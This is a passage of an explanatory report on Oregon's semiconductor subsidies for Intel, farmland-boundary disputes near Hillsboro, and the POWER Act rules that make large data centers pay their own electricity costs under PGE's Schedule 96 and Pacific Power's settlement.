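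It is unclear what Intel would owe if it missed the hiring target, because the program's report gives no repayment figure. SB 4 lets the state penalize a company that willfully made a false statement to get a grant, but a company can miss a hiring target without having lied. If the contract required Intel to repay in proportion to the missing jobs, stopping at 424 would cost the company about $96 million. The amount owed would also depend heavily on whether the contract counts new positions at D1X or growth in Intel's whole Oregon workforce, since Intel could meet the first test and fall far short on the second.

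The state treats Intel's spending on the project as confidential, but readers can work out most of it from the state's own table. The report puts total capital spending by grant recipients at $3.18 billion, and the figures it publishes for individual companies add up to $982 million. The remaining $2.2 billion must have come from Intel and the wafer maker Siltronic, the two companies whose spending is confidential. Siltronic's grant was only $1.5 million. KGW reported that Intel had said it would spend $36 billion upgrading its Oregon sites.

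Other recipients did less. Microchip Technology received $11 million for its Gresham factory but had created no jobs by the end of 2024. *Oregon CHIPS Update* (Means and Carney, 2025), a review by two state officials, found that the requirement to seek federal money had kept many Oregon chip companies from applying. The program returned $29.6 million unspent.

### The federal award

Federal support was many times larger. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for projects in four states, including $1.86 billion for Hillsboro. The award was $600 million less than the preliminary deal in March, and Intel gave up $11 billion in federal loans. Officials attributed the reduction to a separate $3 billion defense contract, but the Bend Bulletin also pointed to Intel's worsening finances. It was unclear whether Intel would build the planned fourth phase of D1X.

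NIST expected the Hillsboro award to support 500 factory jobs and 2,000 construction jobs. The award works out to $3.7 million per factory job, although the jobs estimate leaves out Intel's larger investment plans. The federal government was mainly paying to keep advanced chip development in the United States; the award would be very expensive as a jobs program.

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to buy nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Almost $6 billion of that came from chip grants already awarded but not yet paid, according to Price, Liedtke and Buckley (2025), in *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*. Hillsboro's mayor, Beach Pace, was optimistic about the stake. In Axios' *How Intel's turbulence could shake out for Hillsboro* (2025), the Portland State University economist Rajiv Sharma worried that companies would no longer believe government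 promises not to intervene. Federal taxpayers can gain from the deal if Intel recovers, but Oregon got no shares for its grant, so it benefits only through taxes and jobs.

### The farmland north of Hillsboro

Oregon draws urban growth boundaries around its cities to protect the farms and forests outside them, and moving a boundary can take years. SB 4 let the governor bring up to eight sites inside these boundaries by executive order, with any appeal going straight to the state Supreme Court. Supporters argued that chip companies would not wait for the normal process. The Oregon Farm Bureau opposed the bill, and Representative Anna Scharf warned in Fortune (2023) that farmland, "once it is paved over, can never be reclaimed."

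Kotek had until December 31, 2024 to use the power. That September, she proposed adding 373 acres north of Hillsboro as part of a bid for a federal semiconductor research center. The City of Hillsboro favored the area because it was close to existing factories, suppliers and skilled workers. Nellie McAdams of the Oregon Agricultural Trust replied in OPB's *Groups spar over protecting farms or making way for semiconductor industry* (2024) that nobody had produced evidence that the bid depended on those acres. The League of Women Voters of Oregon argued that research centers do not usually need much land and that the Portland region already had up to 7,450 acres of surplus industrial land inside its boundaries.

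The league's figure doesn't contradict the task force, because thousands of scattered acres may not include a 500-acre site. But 373 acres would not have met the task force's standard either, and the opponents had the better argument about this proposal. Oregon lost the federal center, and on December 27 Kotek announced she would not bring in the land.

Senator Janeen Sollman of Hillsboro tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 1586, which would have added the same 373 acres and set aside another 1,400 for industry over the next 50 years. This would have undone a 2014 deal that reserved the land for farming for 50 years. Pace told lawmakers that few sites in Oregon had been studied more thoroughly. Aaron Nichols, who farms nearby, said speculators were already pricing farmers out, according to OPB's *Oregon senators court tech development near Hillsboro over farm group objections* (2026). The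 bill would also have opened the refundable research credit to companies of Intel's size, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *Section Contents* (2026).

A major reason the bill failed was a clause that would have allowed data centers as an "accessory" to a factory, warehouse or research facility. Opponents feared that farmland would go to buildings that employ few people. Figueroa (2026) reported in *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers* that Sollman dropped the bill on March 3, after legislators had extended public testimony twice. The land remains outside the boundary.

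### Fewer jobs at a recovering company

Intel employed about 23,000 people in Oregon at its peak. It laid off 1,300 in October 2024 and announced 2,392 more layoffs in July 2025. Sherwood (2025) reported in *Intel expands layoffs, cutting more than 10% of Oregon workforce* that these included more than 300 engineers who develop new chip processes. Another 669 cuts followed in November, leaving about 18,000 workers, according to Buckley (2025) in *Intel will cut another 669 workers in Oregon*. The net loss of about 5,000 jobs is almost twice the number Intel had promised to add.

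Intel's shares then rose from under $45 in April 2026 to a record close of $140.94 on June 22, because AI companies needed processors for their data centers. Economists still expected few new jobs in Oregon. Buckley (2026) reported in *Intel recent market rise may not lead to job rebound* that shortages of materials and skilled workers would limit hiring, and that manufacturing employment in Washington County had fallen by about 3,500 since March 2025.

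Supporters of the subsidies can fairly answer that headcount is the wrong measure. A state with plenty of land and cheap power can attract an ordinary factory, but very few places have the people and equipment to develop a new chip process. Losing that work would also hurt the suppliers and smaller chip companies around Hillsboro, and Oregon would struggle to get it back. But the work would also be hard for Intel to move, so the company might well have kept it in Oregon without the grant. Intel also laid off some of the engineers who do this work despite receiving the grant.

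The argument against the subsidies is that they deepen Oregon's dependence on one company. The state relies heavily on personal income tax, and Axios put average pay for the at-risk workers at $110,000. If Oregon collects 7% or 8% of that, losing 5,000 jobs costs it about $40 million a year until the workers find similar jobs in the state. The grant is small compared with Intel's Oregon tax breaks, which exceed $300 million a year according to Notebookcheck's *Intel to eliminate 2,392 Oregon jobs by mid-July* (2025). A legislator who wants to reduce the dependence should probably start with the tax breaks.

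In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion and its data center revenue rose 78%, but its net income fell 18% to $3.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The company expected the slump in PC sales to last into 2027. By November 2, its shares had fallen to $59.97, 57% below their June record. On November 19, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel continues layoffs with cuts to its IT department* that new cuts had affected hundreds of employees and that Intel's worldwide workforce had shrunk by 27,800 under its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan.

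Intel plans to switch some capacity at its Oregon factories from 18A chips for PCs to server processors for data centers, made with an older process, Intel 3, according to Megaw (2026) in *Intel Stock Falls 57% From Its Peak as Company Plans Production Shift*. This should keep the factories busy, but it may need few extra workers because it reassigns existing capacity. In July Intel had put $5.7 billion into expanding production with the same process in Ireland, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel invests $5.7 billion in Ireland fab*. The company expects the change in Oregon to start contributing in the second half of 2027, less than two years before its deadline for the 2,600 jobs.

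## Charging data centers for the power they use

Data centers account for most of the recent growth in heavy demand at Portland General Electric (PGE), Oregon's largest electric utility, though Intel's fabs also use a great deal of electricity. Those data centers were paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid close to 20, Samayoa (2026) reported in *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity*. In 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 3546, the POWER Act, which makes large data centers a separate class of customer that must pay its own costs.

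### Why a low price does not prove a subsidy

Large users normally pay less per kilowatt-hour, partly because they need less of the grid. Portland General Electric (2024) set its basic household rates for 2025 at 7.0 cents per kilowatt-hour for distribution (local poles, wires and transformers) and 3.5 cents for energy. A data center usually gets its power through dedicated equipment, so it has little use for residential wires.

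Data centers also run day and night. PGE's data centers have a load factor of 79%, meaning their average use is 79% of their peak. If a kilowatt of generating capacity costs $100 a year, a data center with that load factor gets about 6,900 kilowatt-hours a year from it, at 1.4 cents each. Households that average 40% of their peak get about 3,500, at 2.9 cents each. In this example, households pay about twice as much per kilowatt-hour for capacity, even though neither group subsidizes the other.

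When the grid has to grow, utilities traditionally pool the cost of new power plants and transmission lines and divide it among customer classes, largely by their share of peak demand. If households account for 45% of peak demand, they pay $45 million toward a $100 million line, even if only data centers needed it.

There is decent evidence of this. According to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), PGE testified that growth in demand brought in $40.8 million in revenue but raised power costs by about $12.4 million more than that. Samayoa reported that the Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), which represents residential customers, put the cost of growth around Hillsboro at $210 million.

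Supporters of the bill relied on a weaker argument. Their leaflet, *Protecting Families from Large Energy Users*, noted that household bills at PGE and Pacific Power had risen nearly 50% since 2021 and that the two utilities had disconnected nearly 58,000 households in 2024. Those figures show people were struggling to pay, but utilities also faced higher costs for fuel and wildfire prevention in those years.

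### What the POWER Act requires

The act covers any facility that uses, or can use, at least 20 megawatts and whose main business is data processing, web hosting or related computing services. Twenty megawatts is about what a large paper mill uses. *POWER Act Implementation* (Moser and Stevens, 2026) also lists cryptocurrency mines. The act doesn't cover chip fabs, which can easily use more than 20 megawatts, because they make goods.

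The PUC must put these facilities in a class with its own rates. It can charge the class in proportion to the cost of serving it, or bill particular costs directly to the data center that caused them. Each data center must sign a contract for at least ten years and pay a minimum amount that the PUC sets based on the center's projected use. The PUC must also consider whether the rates would interfere with Oregon's clean energy targets.

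The Senate passed the bill on a party-line vote, and five Republicans in the House voted for it with the Democrats (Baumhardt, *Oregon to protect residential electric customers from subsidizing data centers*).

### A 100-megawatt site under Schedule 96

On May 7, 2026, the PUC applied the act for the first time in Order 26-154, which created Schedule 96, PGE's tariff for large data centers. Suppose a company asks PGE for 100 megawatts for a new site near Hillsboro.

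The company must first get through a queue. A 2021 law, House Bill 2021, requires PGE to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below a baseline by 2030, 90% by 2035 and 100% by 2040, and these limits stay the same when demand grows. PGE therefore can't connect the site until there is a reliable plan to supply it without impeding progress toward those targets. The company can speed this up by paying for its own emissions-free generation, buying from another supplier or agreeing to cut its use when the grid is strained. If it has no workable plan, a company behind it in the queue that has one can go first.

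The contract's minimum term is ten years for 20 megawatts, plus one year for each additional 10 megawatts, up to a total of 30 years. The minimum for this site is 18 years. The company must have a strong credit rating or post collateral. It also pays a deposit equal to two years of minimum transmission charges. PGE returns the deposit in the second and third years of service if the site is using at least 80% of its reserved capacity and following any agreed plan for flexible use.

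At an average of 80% of capacity, the site uses 100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8, or about 701 million kilowatt-hours a year. Sites of 100 megawatts or more pay a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $7 million a year for this site. Its power would have cost about $56 million at the old price of 8 cents, so the surcharge alone adds an eighth. The money pays for energy efficiency, home repairs and small-scale energy equipment for people who struggle with their bills.

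If demand for AI disappoints and the site never draws more than 60 megawatts, PGE still bills it for 90% of the capacity it reserved, or 90,000 kilowatts. If *g* and *t* are the monthly generation and transmission rates per kilowatt, the site owes 90,000 × (*g* + *t*) a month instead of 60,000 × (*g* + *t*), which is 50% more. It must also pay the full cost of the local distribution equipment that PGE built for it, and it would not qualify to get its deposit back. The surcharge would fall, because it applies to actual use. Even at a constant 60 megawatts, the site would use 526 million kilowatt-hours a year and pay a surcharge of about $5.3 million.

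If the site draws 105 megawatts, the extra 5 megawatts incur a penalty of four times the transmission rate plus 1.5 times the generation rate for each hour. If the company leaves after ten years, it owes the minimum charges for the remaining eight years, plus whatever value is left in the distribution equipment. PGE can refund some or all of this exit fee if another customer takes over the capacity within three years.

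### What each side wanted

PGE and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, wanted the minimum charge set at 80% of reserved capacity. PGE pointed out that only one comparable utility used 90%, and only for customers above 150 megawatts. Amazon accepted PGE's exit fee on the understanding that the minimum would be no higher than 80%.

A coalition of climate and community groups, including Climate Solutions and Columbia Riverkeeper, replied that a lower minimum encourages companies to reserve power they don't need. At 80%, a company can reserve 112.5 megawatts for the same minimum payment as for 100 megawatts at 90%. The PUC chose 90%, reasoning that other customers could use a data center's share of the system about a fifth of the time, though often not when they needed it. The 90% figure is a sensible compromise between 80% and 100%, but the PUC did not really calculate it.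 The PUC applied the same minimum to new large contracts under Schedule 90, an older tariff for the biggest industrial users, so the owner of a new fab could face it too.

The parties disagreed more sharply about who should pay for growth. PGE proposed a "peak growth modifier", which would divide the cost of new plants and shared lines according to how much each customer class had added to peak demand. If data centers caused 90% of the growth, they would pay 90% of the cost. But PGE initially wanted to look back only three years, with the period growing to ten over time. After that, everyone would share the cost. CUB objected that power plants and transmission lines last for decades. CUB's director, Bob Jenks, argued in OPB's *Utility watchdogs accuse PGE of skirting new law* (2025) for billing data centers directly until there was evidence that an asset no longer mainly served them.

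The PUC adopted PGE's formula without the time limit. A growth-related asset stays in the formula until someone shows that customers use the system differently. Dropping the limit was probably the most valuable change for households, because a data center on an 18-year contract would otherwise have stopped paying extra for growth long before the contract ended.

The Alliance of Western Energy Consumers, which represents industrial customers, warned that PGE builds for demand that arrives years later, so basing charges on recent growth could bill the wrong class of customers. The PUC partly addressed this by including forecast demand in the formula. It also accepted the alliance's method for adjusting for extreme weather, but rejected its request to limit the case to data centers.

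The PUC left two issues that CUB raised for PGE's next general rate case. CUB testified that two Hillsboro substations, Shute and Evergreen, serve no residential customers, and asked the PUC to bill their costs to large users. PGE said the substations served several kinds of customer but did not give a breakdown. The PUC found the evidence insufficient and ordered PGE to study who uses the substations and file the results in the rate case. The dispute dates from 2023, and households may keep paying toward the substations in the meantime. CUB also showed that households fund 60% of the spending by Energy Trust of Oregon, which runs efficiency programs, while only 40% goes to residential programs.

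Amazon called the clean power queue discriminatory and argued that it could be an illegal refusal of service. PGE called the idea "breathtaking" in its effects on customers and its lack of detail. The PUC answered that a delay is not a refusal, especially when a company can end it by bringing its own clean power. Amazon's better argument was that data centers might move to another utility, with no benefit to the climate. The PUC conceded that this could happen but said it still had to enforce the emissions law.

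The climate groups and the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, which represents tribes with treaty fishing rights on the river, proposed the surcharge. PGE, Amazon, the industrial customers and the PUC's own staff all opposed it. The Data Center Coalition cited a statute that forbids the PUC from creating a "different public purpose charge" from the one in law. The PUC replied that the surcharge is not that kind of charge because it depends on kilowatt-hours instead of the size of the bill, and because none of the money goes to general purposes such as low-income housing. It also admitted that the regional costs the surcharge is meant to offset are hard to measure. The surcharge looks like the part of the order most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

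The tribes got less on their other requests. They asked for efficiency standards, mandatory consultation and a pause until PGE had assessed how its tariff might harm tribes and vulnerable communities. The PUC urged PGE to consult the tribes but did not order it to. It rejected the pause for the strong reason that data centers would have kept connecting under the old, weaker rules.

The Data Center Coalition asked the PUC to reconsider the order. The PUC rejected the request in part, and CUB expected the coalition to go to the Oregon Court of Appeals, according to Oregon CUB's *Agreement Reached on Pacific Power Data Center Protections*.

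### Small savings for households

The PUC approved the resulting rates on July 7, 2026, and they took effect the next day. Data center rates rose by an average of 29%, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026). *Oregon approves PGE's 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law* (Samayoa, 2026) gives the more exact figure of 29.7%. Household rates fell by 1.3%, commercial rates by 2.1% and other industrial rates by 1.4%.

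A typical household saves $1.91 a month, or about $23 a year. The saving is small because PGE has at least 16 data centers in the new class but about 963,000 customers altogether. A 29% increase raises the data center price from 8 cents to a little over 10 cents, which is still about half of what households pay. That gap could be fair for the reasons above.

The July decision divided PGE's existing revenue differently but did not reduce it. PGE has since asked for another $178.8 million a year, an average increase of about 4.8% across all customers, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (2026) and the notices published with it. If households got the average increase, they would pay about $7 more a month, more than three times what they have just saved. The PUC will decide in June 2027. The main benefit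 of Schedule 96 is therefore likely to be the costs that households avoid later, which will be much harder to see on a bill.

### Pacific Power's different method

Pacific Power, the state's second-largest investor-owned electric utility, has few data centers but many applicants. The Corvallis Advocate's *Pacific Power and State Regulators Near Deal* (2026) reported that the utility reached a settlement in September 2026 after months of talks with PUC staff, CUB and environmental and community groups. The PUC approved the settlement on November 13, and the rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

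Here each new data center signs its own contract and pays directly for all the generation and local equipment it needs. *Oregon Orders Data Centers to Pay Their Own Power Costs* (Megaw, 2026) reports contract terms of 10 to 30 years, exit fees and the same 1-cent surcharge for sites above 100 megawatts. The company must have enough credit or collateral to cover its exit fee, and Pacific Power must check this every two years. This protection is useful because companies' finances can change quickly in this industry.

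CUB called the settlement the strongest yet from a for-profit electric utility. That is probably right for generation, but PGE's method can charge data centers more for transmission. Pacific Power will divide the cost of a shared line by use, so a 50-megawatt data center on a 100-megawatt line pays half. If the utility built the line only because of the data center, a formula based on growth, like PGE's, could charge data centers for nearly all of it.

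Pacific Power's household customers will get no rate cut because the settlement mainly covers new sites. The PUC may deal with Idaho Power, which serves part of eastern Oregon, in a later case.

### Data centers outside the act

The POWER Act applies only to investor-owned utilities, but many of Oregon's largest data centers buy power elsewhere. Umatilla Electric Cooperative serves Amazon's sites in Morrow and Umatilla counties, and Northern Wasco County People's Utility District serves Google in The Dalles. The cooperative's members and the district's voters elect the boards that set their rates, which the PUC does not regulate.

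A local board answers to the people who pay the bills and can write its own contracts with data centers, which is a reasonable argument for leaving these utilities alone. But the board doesn't answer to PGE's customers, who draw on the same regional supply of clean power and transmission. At the PUC's hearing in January, CUB agreed that data centers could settle elsewhere in Oregon and push up regional costs without paying PGE anything. Stricter terms at PGE make those other territories more attractive to data centers.

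### Water, nitrates and tax breaks

Power rates also don't address water use, and many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water. The climate groups, the tribes and PUC staff all wanted PGE to report how much water its data centers use. The PUC agreed that water was a significant concern but left it out of the required reports because it falls under the Oregon Water Resources Department.

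In The Dalles, the public waited more than a year for such figures. The city went to court to keep Google's water use from The Oregonian, then gave up in December 2022. Its records showed that Google used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. Google had agreed to pay for improvements to the city's water system and to hand over water rights, but residents could not judge whether the deal was good while the city kept Google's water use secret.

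Morrow County's groundwater is contaminated with nitrate, which can be dangerous to infants in drinking water. The county declared an emergency in 2022 after tests found levels above the federal limit of 10 milligrams per liter in many private wells. Fertilizer and manure from farms are the main sources, and the groundwater was contaminated long before Amazon arrived. Data centers can still worsen the contamination. If a cooling system evaporates three-quarters of its water, the nitrate in the remaining quarter is four times as concentrated, although the total amount hasn't changed. The Port of Morrow sends wastewater from food processors and data centers to farms for irrigation, and in 2022 the state fined it $2.1 million for putting too much nitrogen on fields.

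Baumhardt reported that Representative Bobby Levy's family business sold farmland to Amazon for a data center in 2021 and receives wastewater for irrigation. Levy was excused from voting on the day the House passed the POWER Act.

Local governments also use tax breaks to compete for data centers. Under Oregon's enterprise zone program, rural counties can exempt a project from property tax for up to 15 years, usually in exchange for negotiated payments. In 2023, Morrow County approved a package for five Amazon data centers worth an estimated $1 billion over its life. The payments matter a great deal to a small county, and a data center adds little demand for schools or roads. But most of a data center's taxable value is in its buildings and servers, and it employs few people once construction ends, so a county that waives the property tax gives up most of the revenue it could have collected.

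PUC officials Moser and Stevens briefed Governor Kotek's Data Center Advisory Committee on the POWER Act on June 26, 2026. In early July, Kotek said she was looking forward to the committee's recommendations and to working with lawmakers in the session that starts in January 2027. The PUC can adjust Schedule 96 itself, but extending the act to cooperatives and public utility districts would take a new law.
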